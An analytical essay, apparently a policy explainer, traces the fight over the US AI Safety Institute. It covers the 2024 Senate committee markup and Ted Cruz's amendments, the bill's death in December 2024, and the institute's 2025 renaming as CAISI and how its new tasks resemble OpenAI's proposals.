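Some of the suspicion about AISI came from an earlier, much stronger proposal. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems, and senators of both parties supported the idea. ITIF's *Washington Confronts a New AI Fight* (2023) recorded objections from the industry's side. One leading lobbyist called the idea "baffling", and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called it "seriously flawed". The center signed both letters in favor of AISI the following year, so it evidently saw a large difference between licensing AI and testing it.

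The first three steps Cruz describes, in which companies exaggerate dangers, supply officials and praise a new agency, could happen even if the agency could only give advice. His conclusion about competition depends on a licensing requirement. A small developer would then have to pay for the required tests and wait for a decision before selling its model, and the agency could turn it down. Former employees of large companies might decide what counted as safe enough. Stigler's airline board kept new carriers out under those conditions.

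Neither the Senate bill nor the House version, led by Obernolte and the California Democrat Ted Lieu, required a license. Congress would have had to pass another law to require one. Cruz could reasonably worry that a permanent institute with trained testers would make such a law easier to pass, but opponents could have fought that law when someone proposed it.

Altman had turned against licensing by May 2025, when he told Cruz at a hearing that a government approval process for AI would be "disastrous". The industry's position has since shifted again. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (September 2026) reported that technology companies were warning more and more urgently about AI's dangers, and described Trump and Congress as in no hurry to act. If Congress takes up a licensing bill, the size of its exemption for small developers will matter far more to competition than anything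 in the 2024 bills.

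## What did the objections do in Congress in 2024?

Cruz lost every roll call he forced on the AISI bill in committee, but Democrats let him add two amendments without a separate vote on either. The bill died in December 2024, after Republicans had won the presidency and the Senate.

### The bill before the committee

After postponing the session several times, the Senate Commerce Committee met on July 31 with 33 bills on its agenda. Cruz had filed dozens of amendments. An industry source told Axios that the amendments could take up hours that other senators did not want to spend.

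Cantwell and Young had rewritten their bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, since introducing it in April. The new version, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024), gave NIST's director 90 days to establish AISI and made the institute's mission to help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways of assessing AI systems. It dropped several functions that the April text had given AISI, including extending NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI, writing guidelines for keeping AI from violating "privacy rights or other rights", and helping agencies track harm caused by AI. A separate clause denied the director any new enforcement authority.

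Another section addressed the worry that voluntary standards might still be a burden. It required the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report on federal rules that hold back AI innovation, taking into account the effect of voluntary standards.

### Cruz's amendments

Cruz's main proposals expressed different objections, and the committee did not vote separately on all of them.

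| Proposal | Objection behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the bill with a ten-year moratorium | The bill extended Biden's approach to AI | Filed but not called up |
| Bar compulsory environmental assessments of AI | NIST's list of risks would turn into regulation | Failed, 12–14 |
| Repeal Executive Order 14110 | Biden was copying European regulation | Failed, 12–14 |
| Require Congress to approve foreign agreements on AI regulation | Officials would import European rules | Failed, 11–15 |
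| Bar agency policies on equitable design, disparate impact and misinformation | Agencies would impose their political views on AI | Accepted in a package |
| Certify and audit outside fellows | People paid by outside groups would do the government's work | Accepted in a package |

Cruz's moratorium, the most sweeping amendment, would have replaced the whole bill with a ten-year ban on AI regulations found in Biden's order, in the 2022 White House document known as the AI Bill of Rights, or in anything similar. It would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. The amendment had no co-sponsors, according to Axios. In December Axios wrote that Cruz had "raised" it at the session, but in the video published by Forbes he never called it up on this bill. The law firm DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) mentions an attempt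 to delete the section establishing AISI. That did not reach a vote either, so senators never voted on the institute separately from the rest of the bill.

Cruz did call up his proposal to stop the government from requiring environmental impact assessments or climate analyses for AI development. He pointed out that NIST had listed environmental impacts among the risks in the Generative AI Profile. He said the bill would give AISI authority to make NIST's framework "the standard for regulating AI", and that agencies that adopted it would then demand assessments. He could imagine any use of AI falling under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major actions.

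The bill gave him little basis for this. Cantwell and Young had removed the framework from AISI's functions, and AISI could not have required an assessment from anyone. The environmental law he cited covers a private company's use of AI only when a federal action, such as a permit or a grant, is involved. Cantwell made none of these points and instead defended government work on standards in general, saying that standards affect about 93% of world trade.

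A better test came later that morning, when Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed amending another AI bill to create a NIST program to measure AI's environmental effects, with voluntary reporting by developers. He argued that NIST's framework should include climate change among its risks, which is what Cruz had warned about. But John Hickenlooper of Colorado, the Democrat leading that bill, opposed the amendment, and Markey withdrew it because he did not have the votes. Cruz was right that some Democrats wanted NIST to work on the subject, but the committee's Democratic majority was not ready to pass even a voluntary program.

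Cruz predicted that if Trump won, he would rescind Executive Order 14110 on his first day, as Trump later did. Cantwell replied that the order was "not in any of the legislation before us today" apart from Cruz's own amendment. She was nearly correct. The version of the bill that the Senate published in December cites the order once, in a section on sharing government datasets with a research program. The section on AISI in the Cantwell-Young rewrite does not mention it.

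All 12 Republicans who voted supported repeal, including Young, Blackburn and Wicker. These three sponsors evidently saw no contradiction between ending Biden's order and keeping the institute. John Thune, who would soon lead the Senate's Republicans, also called the order "the wrong approach", but he reached the opposite conclusion from Cruz about legislation. He said executive orders "come and go with every administration" and offered his own AI bill as a more certain alternative.

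Young broke with Cruz over an amendment on foreign agreements. Cruz first described it as a requirement to notify Congress, but the text he then read out was much stricter. An agreement with a foreign government on policy for overseeing and regulating private-sector AI would take effect only after both houses passed a resolution approving it. Cruz cited the Commerce Department's April agreement with the UK AI Safety Institute as an example.

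Cantwell objected that Cruz's text would require Congress to approve a memorandum with Japan on testing aircraft materials. It probably would not have, because such a memorandum has nothing to do with regulating AI companies. The text might well have covered the British agreement, although that agreement was nonbinding. Young was the only Republican to vote no. His own bill directed NIST and the Energy Department to seek alliances with "like-minded" governments on AI standards, and barred China from joining until it met its World Trade Organization commitments. He and Cruz both distrusted foreign influence on the rules, but Young wanted American officials to negotiate early enough to shape them.

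### What Democrats accepted to save time

Cantwell accepted two of Cruz's amendments, Cruz 4 and Cruz 5, before the debate began. Amy Klobuchar moved to approve the bill together with nine amendments from senators of both parties, including those two. After the three roll calls, the committee passed the whole package by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), without having debated either of Cruz's two amendments.

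One of the amendments barred federal policies on fairness in AI that many Democrats supported. A committee spokesperson told IT Brew that Cantwell had accepted it to avoid giving Cruz "a platform to amplify divisive rhetoric and delay committee progress", and that she expected "many opportunities to fix the legislation" later. The spokesperson also said that the other Republican senators supported the amendment. The voice vote is therefore weak evidence of what Democrats thought of Cruz's argument, since they accepted a provision they expected to remove in order to save time they needed that day.

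Reporters gave different accounts of Cruz's amendments to the bill. MeriTalk wrote that "at least one" had succeeded, and Transformer wrote that "several" had. MeriTalk also wrote that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would issue the resulting directive, while Transformer named the President. The published bill is consistent with both, since under section 304 the President, "acting through the Director" of that office, would issue the directive within seven days of the bill becoming law. IT Brew described a ban on what generative AI could recommend, but the directive would have applied to federal agencies, not to chatbots.

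Agencies could not have adopted any rule, policy or guidance that would "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" any of 13 listed ideas. The first nine concern race and sex, for example the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist. They closely follow a list in an order on diversity training that Trump signed in September 2020 and Biden revoked. The last four deal with AI:

- Developers should design AI systems equitably, to prevent disparate impacts. A disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than another.
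- Developers or users of AI should change their input data to prevent such impacts.
- They should assess a system's effects on equity before putting it into use.
- Agencies should review input data to make sure that a system fits their view of bias or misinformation and does not contradict the government's positions.

Because the ban covered recommendations as well as requirements, it would have applied to NIST's voluntary guidance. NIST's Generative AI Profile had suggested that developers change their mix of training data to reduce bias, and section 304 would probably have forbidden that suggestion. The ban would also have affected other agencies. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against job discrimination, encouraged employers to check whether hiring software rejected some groups at higher rates. The commission could probably no longer have recommended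 that employers run those checks before using the software, though employers would still have been liable for unlawful disparate impacts under the Civil Rights Act.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data scientist at Brown University, wrote that the amendment "guts" Biden's order along with any future federal action on AI. That was true of the order's equity provisions but overstated for the rest. Developers would still have had to report on their largest models, and NIST could still have written guidance on AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons.

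The amendment was mainly a ban on federal equity policy for AI. It was narrow on misinformation, the area closest to Cruz's fear of censorship. It addressed agencies' review of input data, which most naturally means the material used to train a model. NIST's advice in the Profile was for developers, and much of it concerned output. The amendment would probably have allowed a recommendation that companies filter "false" answers, because no agency would be reviewing training data. It also didn't clearly cover an AISI official who privately asked a company to change an answer.

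The other accepted amendment was almost certainly section 305, on "temporary fellows", since it fits his July 1 complaint to Raimondo about agency staff paid by outside organizations. The section covers fellows, consultants and others who work for an agency without being federal employees. Before any of them worked on AI under the act, both the worker and the head of the agency would have had to certify that the worker would not do work reserved for government officials. Inspectors general would have audited the arrangements every year and reported who was paying. This was a modest response to the argument about regulatory capture. It would have made outside funding easier to trace, but it would not have applied to Paul Christiano, AISI's head of AI safety, because he was a federal employee.

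Cruz's most direct charge of censorship that day was against a different bill, the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. He said its enforcement powers could help the "radical left" to "censor speech", and that its costs would entrench large companies. Thune, its lead sponsor, replied that the bill was not based on Biden's order and kept burdens light. Cruz's amendment to limit enforcement to critical infrastructure failed by voice vote.

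### The Republicans who wanted an institute

Young, Blackburn, Wicker and Rounds sponsored the AISI bill for reasons that also appealed to conservatives. They argued that the United States would compete better if its government helped write the standards. Young said he wanted AI to develop "in a manner that reflects our democratic values". In Ripon Advance, a news service that follows Republican lawmakers, *Senate committee passes bipartisan AI bill supported by Blackburn, Young* presented the bill as a way for government and industry to coordinate and make the most of AI. The committee added a clause barring entities controlled by China and certain other foreign governments from using AISI's resources.

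A voice vote does not record who was opposed, so the exact split among the committee's Republicans over AISI is unknown. The nearest comparison is that morning's roll call on the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to computing power and data. It passed 19–7. About half of the Republicans voted for it, including Young, Blackburn and Wicker, and Cruz voted against it. Republicans, who had all opposed Biden's order minutes earlier, disagreed over whether the government should support AI research.

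In September, the Republican-majority House Science Committee approved Obernolte and Lieu's version, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. The bill would have created a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" within NIST, leaving "safety" out of the name. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) lists differences between the House and Senate bills, including who would set up the office. The House bill assigned this to the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, and the Senate bill to "the Director". In practice, the same person holds both posts at NIST.

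Young was also willing to drop the word. In December he told Axios that he was "happy to call it something else" and to edit the bill to meet "the needs or concerns of anyone". He also said that since he and his colleagues had settled on the idea, "there has never been a person that has offered a substantive objection to it".

Taken literally, that was wrong. Cruz had objected to a specific provision of the bill, on foreign alliances, and Young had voted against the amendment that would have limited them. Winfree had argued in October that large companies would capture AISI. Young had also voted for Cruz's amendment on environmental assessments, which suggests he took at least one of the concerns seriously.

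Young had a better point if he meant that nobody had shown how a voluntary testing office would cause the harm its critics predicted. Cruz's objections mostly concerned Biden's order, the Generative AI Profile, or regulation that another agency or a later Congress might impose. Young could reasonably answer that Congress should restrict those things directly, as he had tried to do when he voted to repeal the order. Changing the name did not answer the charge of capture, since the renamed center would still have relied on the same companies for access to their models.

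### How the bill failed in December

Even supporters had doubted that the bill would pass before the election. *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), a mid-August analysis by the law firm Mintz, said that any of the committee's AI bills was unlikely to pass because so little time was left. The better chance was to attach them to must-pass year-end legislation, such as the annual defense bill. Tony Samp, head of AI policy at DLA Piper, said in Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024) that November and December had "always been the window" for a compromise.

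This route gave a few senators a lot of power. Leaders negotiating a defense bill usually want the senior members of both parties on the relevant committee to agree before they add an unrelated measure. Cruz was the senior Republican on the committee responsible for AISI. Sponsors could have sought a separate vote, but such a vote can take days of the Senate's time without unanimous consent, and Schumer had little time to spare.

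Schumer said in December that he and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after the election. As a Democrat and a sponsor of the AISI bill, he had reason to blame them, but Axios's reporting partly supports him. It attributed the failure to a few Republican hold-outs, including Cruz, who saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. Cantwell formally reported the AISI bill to the Senate on December 18, the day senators passed the defense bill without it, and she never got the chance to fix Cruz's amendment on the floor.

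The election probably mattered more than the arguments. Cruz had made nearly all of those arguments by July, but at that point he could not win a vote on the order or stop the committee from approving the bill. By December he was about to become chairman, and his party would soon control the White House and both houses of Congress. Republicans who disliked the bill could wait a few weeks and write their own, and even those who liked the idea had less reason to compromise with Schumer.

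Other bills stalled too, which makes it harder to attribute the outcome to the specific objections to AISI. The TEST AI Act, on facilities for testing AI systems, stalled even though Thune was a leading sponsor and nobody had accused it of creating a censorship office. But Cruz was not blocking all AI legislation, since the Senate unanimously passed his own Take It Down Act in early December.

Still, the objection that AISI was Biden's project helped decide how Republicans used their new power, and the election made it more persuasive. A vote against codifying AISI in July would protect Trump's freedom to act only if he won. By December he had won and was weeks away from revoking the order, and a law establishing the institute would have limited what he could do next. The arguments about speech and competition appear less in accounts of the refusal. Young had said he would bring the bill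 back in 2025, but the U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which has the same name apart from the year, did not reach the Senate until February 2026.

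## How far did the objections shape the institute's renaming in 2025?

No law protected AISI, so the Trump administration could close it, ignore it or repurpose it. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he made a complaint about censorship that sounded much like Cruz's. But most of the work he gave the renamed office more closely resembles a proposal from OpenAI and Biden's own instructions to AISI.

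### From the January order to the March instructions

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on January 23, 2025. In it, he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He made it national policy to keep the United States dominant in AI to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Republicans had also used the phrase "human flourishing" in their platform when they promised to repeal Biden's order.

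Trump did not mention AISI, NIST or censorship in the order. Besides ordering the review of agencies' work under Biden, he gave his advisers 180 days to produce an AI action plan and the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. One memorandum contained the purchasing rule that Cruz would cite in April as a way for NIST's voluntary framework to become binding.

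Vice President JD Vance came much closer to the objections on February 11, at an international AI summit in Paris. He told the other governments that he was there to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He then made three arguments that Cruz had used the year before:

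- On competition, he said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, political leaders should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent.
- On speech, he accepted that governments should protect children from predators online, but objected to keeping adults from "an opinion that the government thinks is misinformation".
- On foreign rules, he said the United States would not accept governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

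Vance was criticizing the European Union and large companies, and did not mention AISI. He also warned that hostile governments were using AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and told his audience not to become dependent on their technology. Critics of AISI had hardly discussed that subject.

American business and free-market groups welcomed the speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting European-style "speech-limiting" regulation. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

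AISI was losing people by then. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure in early February, and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year. On February 19, news reports said that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 NIST employees. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that AISI was especially exposed because the cuts targeted probationary employees, usually those in their first year, and most of AISI's staff were that new.

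The planned dismissals are poor evidence that the administration had accepted the case against AISI. Officials were selecting people by length of service across the government, and the same test threatened the NIST staff who ran a subsidy program for semiconductor factories. At a House hearing in January 2026, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said more than 400 people had been fired from NIST, but he did not say how many had worked for AISI.

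The first known change to AISI's work came in March, when NIST gave new instructions to outside scientists who did research with the institute. The magazine Wired reported the instructions, and *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) summarized its report. NIST told the scientists to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The previous version of their agreement had encouraged researchers to look for bias and discrimination in models' output.

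Smith, who directs a research program on responsible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, opposed the change and noted that its language echoed Trump's order. "Ideological bias", "human flourishing" and "economic competitiveness" all appear in the order, the last two side by side, so whoever wrote the instructions had probably read it. Cruz had also complained about AI "fairness" and may have helped make the subject unpopular among Republicans, but the wording of the instructions traces back to the White House.

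As an example of such research, Smith also cited a study she conducted with colleagues. It found that ChatGPT understood people less well when they wrote in varieties of English other than standard American and British, and that its replies were more condescending. A company might want to know this for commercial reasons. In his letters, Cruz treated work on bias mainly as a means of controlling opinion, and NIST's new list of skills included no exception for measuring how well a product works.

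### Lutnick's statement, clause by clause

Lutnick announced the renaming on June 3, "under the direction of President Trump", in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The statement contains a short introduction, a quotation from Lutnick and six groups of tasks.

Lutnick's statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" is the clearest echo of Cruz, who had argued that officials were using safety as a cover for controlling speech. Lutnick said the cover was national security, but in the same quotation he then promised to keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". He gave no example of censorship. He also said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although AISI's standards had not legally limited anyone.

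The renamed center would be the main place in the government for AI companies to arrange testing and joint research. None of the objectors had asked for this, and Winfree, who accused the companies of choosing their own regulators, had reason to dislike it. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had already made AISI the government's primary contact for developers' voluntary tests.

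Lutnick described both the standards and the agreements as "voluntary". That responds to the fear of regulation, but AISI's guidance and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had been voluntary from the start. Lutnick's statement would not stop another agency or a state from making the guidance compulsory.

Lutnick said CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" fits the view of Cruz, who had called AI's existential dangers "all theoretical" and named cybersecurity as a risk worth guarding against. It also fits Winfree's complaint about Paul Christiano's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover. However, AISI had already covered the same three subjects in the appendices to its January 2025 draft on misuse, and Lutnick's "such as" allows for other risks.

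Two of the six groups of tasks deal largely with foreign AI. CAISI would compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition, and look for backdoors (concealed ways to get into or control a system) and other hidden malicious behavior. These tasks match no earlier objection. Cruz's charge of foreign influence concerned a British research group and European regulators, not Chinese AI systems.

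Lutnick said the renamed institute would work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. This also continued earlier practice, since AISI had formed a task force with the same three departments in November 2024.

CAISI would "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and work for American dominance of international AI standards. Cruz had warned that Biden's officials would import European rules, and Lutnick shared his dislike of those rules. But Cruz had wanted to restrain officials by requiring Congress to approve any agreement with a foreign government on regulating AI companies. Lutnick instead told the office to argue for American interests abroad, which is closer to what Todd Young wanted when he voted against Cruz's amendment.

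CAISI would stay in NIST and work regularly with other parts of the Commerce Department, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Anyone worried about informal pressure on companies might have preferred more distance between CAISI and the bureau, because the bureau has power over AI companies that CAISI lacks.

Lutnick did not mention Biden's order, the large companies' support for AISI or the danger to smaller competitors. He also did not make the argument about regulatory capture that Vance had made in Paris four months earlier.

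In a summary for its advisory committee that month, NIST (2025) repeated that CAISI would be industry's main point of contact and would remain within the agency, but left out the accusation of censorship.

### What changed besides the name

Observers disagreed about how much the renaming meant. FedScoop reported at the time that the administration was keeping AISI's core responsibilities. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published a month later, said the new name marked "a deeper change in national priorities", from reducing long-term risk to speed and competitiveness. Some evidence supports each view, since the office kept its powers, budget and main method of work, but the subjects it worked on and its dealings with other countries changed.

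| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Location | NIST | NIST |
| Power to compel companies | None | None |
| Regular annual budget | $10 million | $10 million |
| Testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same two, renegotiated, then Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Main subjects of testing | Cyberattacks, biology, software development, models' safeguards | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, flaws in adversaries' systems |
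| Bias and fairness | A subject for research partners until March 2025 | Not among Lutnick's tasks |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | One of the three founding jobs | Not among Lutnick's tasks |
| Role abroad | Joint tests with Britain and a network of similar institutes | Opposing foreign regulation and promoting American standards |

CAISI's funding in fiscal 2026 was the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop.

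The largest addition was testing adversaries' systems. On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and reported shortcomings and security risks. AISI had planned to work with allies and had published joint tests of American models with the UK AI Safety Institute, but nothing comparable on a Chinese company.

The tasks that disappeared were those most closely related to the dispute about speech. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that in March 2024 Kelly had described watermarking as part of AISI's vision. Watermarks do not stop anyone from publishing, but NIST had treated them as a tool against false information, and Lutnick did not include them in the press release. This omission does not prove that all such work at NIST ended, since other parts of the agency had been doing some of it.

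AISI's consortium of companies and universities kept "safety" in its name for almost a year after the institute dropped the word in June 2025. NIST renamed the group the Artificial Intelligence Consortium in late May 2026. According to The National, NIST said the new name reflected wider goals, including innovation and adoption, and that the group would continue some of its earlier work. The delay suggests that removing the word was not urgent, since NIST could have renamed the consortium in June 2025 too.

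### What officials have said about the reasons

The most useful testimony comes from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who appeared before a House Science subcommittee on January 14, 2026. Jay Obernolte, its Republican chairman, told him that AISI and CAISI performed "many of the same functions" and asked whether Congress should write the center into law. According to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026), Kratsios replied that turning the former safety institute into a body "focused on standards and innovation" had been an important step. He said that NIST should do what it was good at and that its standards would help AI spread through many industries.

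That is an argument about NIST's expertise and about getting businesses to use AI. Kratsios did not mention censorship or name Cruz in his answer. He later complained of an "unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a few frontier models, saying that most industries would use smaller models adapted to a particular purpose. He wanted NIST to develop methods for measuring those. This is another reason to put "standards" in the new name, and it has little to do with the 2024 disputes.

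Kratsios came closer to Cruz's position when Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the full committee, asked about plans to revise NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Kratsios said that "inserting political rhetoric" into NIST's work "devalues and corrupts" it, and that he hoped to depoliticize the agency. In the transcript, he praised the replacement of the safety institute in answer to a separate question, but Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reported the two remarks together, which makes them sound like one policy. His comment to Babin shows that a senior official shared the objection to NIST's guidance on bias and misinformation, but he did not give that objection as the reason for renaming the institute.

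Kratsios also argued that costly rules favor large firms, but he was talking about state laws. He said that if 50 states each had their own rules, "deep-pocketed" technology companies would cope best and small ones would suffer. Cruz had made the same point about AISI, but the argument suits state laws better because AISI could not impose rules.

Lutnick has not publicly said who drafted his statement or whose advice he took, and no former AISI employee is known to have given an account of the decision. In her departure message, Kelly praised her colleagues' technical skill but did not mention the objections. The case for Cruz's influence therefore depends on timing and similar language.

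### Other sources of the same ideas

The timing is only weak evidence that Cruz influenced Lutnick. Cruz made his accusations first, but many other Republicans had also accused the Biden administration of "censorship" since the dispute over social media. House Judiciary Republicans applied the charge to AI in December 2024, and Vance then used the word in Paris on behalf of the White House. Lutnick could have taken it from any of them.

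Repetition of a critic's distinctive ideas would be better evidence of influence than shared vocabulary. Cruz's most distinctive complaints were about outside groups paying for agency staff, the Centre for the Governance of AI's failure to register as a foreign agent, and the purpose of AISI's consortium. Winfree's were about diverted money and the beliefs of AISI's staff. None of these complaints appears in Lutnick's statement.

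OpenAI's proposals do have close counterparts there. On March 13, 2025, the company responded to the White House's request for AI action plan ideas with a submission signed by its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025). He suggested "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute" as a single "front door" to the federal government for American AI companies, overseen by the Commerce Department. In an interview reported by Insurance Journal (2025), he said the institute could be the main point of contact between the government and the industry.

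Several of Lehane's suggestions resemble what Lutnick announced 12 weeks later:

- Lehane wanted companies to take part on a "purely voluntary" basis. Lutnick promised voluntary agreements.
- Lehane wanted the office to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". Lutnick told CAISI to look for "backdoors" and "malign foreign influence".
- Lehane wanted it to compare American AI with that of competitors and adversaries. Lutnick assigned it the same comparison.
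- Lehane wanted American officials to represent companies' interests in standards bodies and press foreign regulators for "pro-growth" policies. Lutnick told CAISI to oppose burdensome foreign rules and secure American dominance of standards.

OpenAI's Lehane had also asked for protection from state AI laws, access to classified information about threats, and an easier route to government contracts for companies that took part. Lutnick offered none of these, and Lehane acknowledged that only Congress could override state law.

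The resemblance does not prove that Lutnick's staff copied OpenAI. Lehane knew the views of the administration he was writing for. He opened by quoting Executive Order 14179 and referred to Vance's speech, so some of the shared language may have come from the White House in the first place. DeepSeek had released a powerful model in January, and many people in Washington were worried about Chinese AI independently of OpenAI. The submission also carried a notice allowing the government to reuse its contents without attribution, so Lutnick's staff could have borrowed from it directly without crediting OpenAI.

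Even so, OpenAI's proposal accounts for more of Lutnick's tasks than all the conservative objections together. This is awkward for Cruz and Winfree, who had warned that the largest developers would shape the office that tested them. The administration shared their dislike of AISI, but redesigned it along lines that OpenAI, one of those developers, had suggested.

On February 13, 2025, two days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would no longer work on societal risks such as bias and misinformation. The Labour government that made this decision did not need the support of any US senator. British ministers may have wanted to please Trump, so the British and American cases aren't independent, but Britain's decision shows that a government could drop the word "safety" and stop work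 on those risks while still wanting a testing institute.

American supporters of AISI had also been willing to drop the word "safety", as the House bill and Young's remarks in December 2024 showed. A Republican administration could have chosen a name like CAISI by listening only to the institute's Republican supporters.

The objectors probably had the most influence on how Lutnick justified the change. By 2025 Republicans had heard for a year, from Cruz as much as anyone, that AI safety was a pretext for controlling speech, so Lutnick could make the charge in one sentence without explaining it. The same campaign may have made it easier for NIST to drop fairness from its instructions in March. It does little to explain why the renamed institute was to test foreign models and serve as industry's point of contact, and testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks had already begun under Biden.

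### Why Republicans kept the office

At his confirmation hearing in late January, Lutnick called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" and praised its approach to cybersecurity, in which the government sets standards without heavy regulation. "We should try to have a light-touch model like that in AI," he said, as Meyer reported. He also wanted other countries to follow American standards. A secretary with those views had a use for a small technical office that could test models and write guidance, and he would have had to replace it if he had closed it.

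The institute's defenders had adapted their arguments to the new administration by February. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the reported cuts at NIST "a gift to China". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the savings would be trivial and the government would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks. Meyer also quoted Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who argued that eliminating AISI would not make American companies more competitive. There is no evidence that these appeals persuaded Lutnick, but the tasks he chose in June fit the argument about China well.

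The industry also wanted to keep the office. In 2024, dozens of companies had asked Congress to make it permanent, and OpenAI now wanted a federal partner that might help it avoid a growing number of state laws. Broadband Breakfast noted that Republicans in Congress were considering a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation when Lutnick made his announcement. A federal testing office made it easier to argue that the federal government could handle AI's risks without the states, although Lutnick did not make that connection himself.

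Control of the office also mattered, because once Trump had won, his appointees could rewrite its tasks and remove the subjects they disliked without asking Congress. Much of the Republican case had been about what Democrats would do with the institute, and that part became less urgent when they no longer ran it. The argument that any such office would attract "unelected bureaucrats" who wanted to control speech applied to CAISI as well, but Lutnick treated censorship as something the previous administration had done.

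The administration was less eager to give up this freedom. At the January 2026 hearing, Kratsios called CAISI an important part of the president's AI agenda, but IAPP reported that he stopped short of saying Congress should establish it by law. Other Republicans had begun to value CAISI's results. Obernolte praised the DeepSeek evaluation at the same hearing, and Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, cited it in a June 2026 letter copied to Lutnick. Budd (2026) wrote that the country's capacity to evaluate frontier AI "will only become more critical".

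## Did the renamed center stop judging what AI systems say?

In the DeepSeek evaluation that Obernolte and Budd praised, CAISI tested the models' political answers by scoring how often they repeated claims made by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). It published the result less than four months after Lutnick had complained of censorship. By then Trump had also set political standards for the language models that federal agencies buy. Conservatives had accused Biden's officials of wanting to decide what AI could say, and the evaluation and the standards help show whether they objected to any such judgment or only to those made by Biden's officials.

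### What the AI Action Plan told NIST and CAISI to do

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. One of its sections, on protecting "free speech and American values", contains three instructions:

- NIST should revise its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).
- Agencies should contract only with developers of advanced language models who keep them objective and free from ideological bias imposed from above.
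- CAISI should study advanced Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of their censorship and their agreement with CCP talking points.

Only the first instruction reduces the government's role. If NIST stops advising companies about misinformation, they can still work on it on their own. That change fits Cruz's complaint well. The White House did not name the Generative AI Profile, which contains most of NIST's advice on false content, although NIST could treat it as part of the same revision.

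The revision was still a plan in January 2026, almost six months later, when Babin asked Kratsios about it. It is unclear whether NIST has published a new version since. A new Profile would matter in Texas, where the state's AI law gives a defense to companies that follow the latest one.

### How the order on "woke AI" works

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on the day the plan came out. Under the order, published as the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, agencies may buy only large language models developed according to two principles:

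- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

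Trump defined DEI broadly enough to include the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Two of his three examples of the problem involved pictures. In one, a model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. But the order covers models that answer in text, and he left it to the budget office to suggest when agencies should apply it to other kinds of models.

A developer can show neutrality largely through disclosure. Trump told the budget office to accept a model's system prompt (the standing instructions its developer gives it), its specifications or its test results as evidence that the developer was open about any ideological judgments. He offered no similar way to show truth-seeking. A company that breaks the terms gets time to correct the problem. If it doesn't, and the agency ends the contract, the company pays to remove the model.

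Vought (2025), the budget office's director, issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on December 11. It requires little paperwork. Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Large developers already publish most of this.

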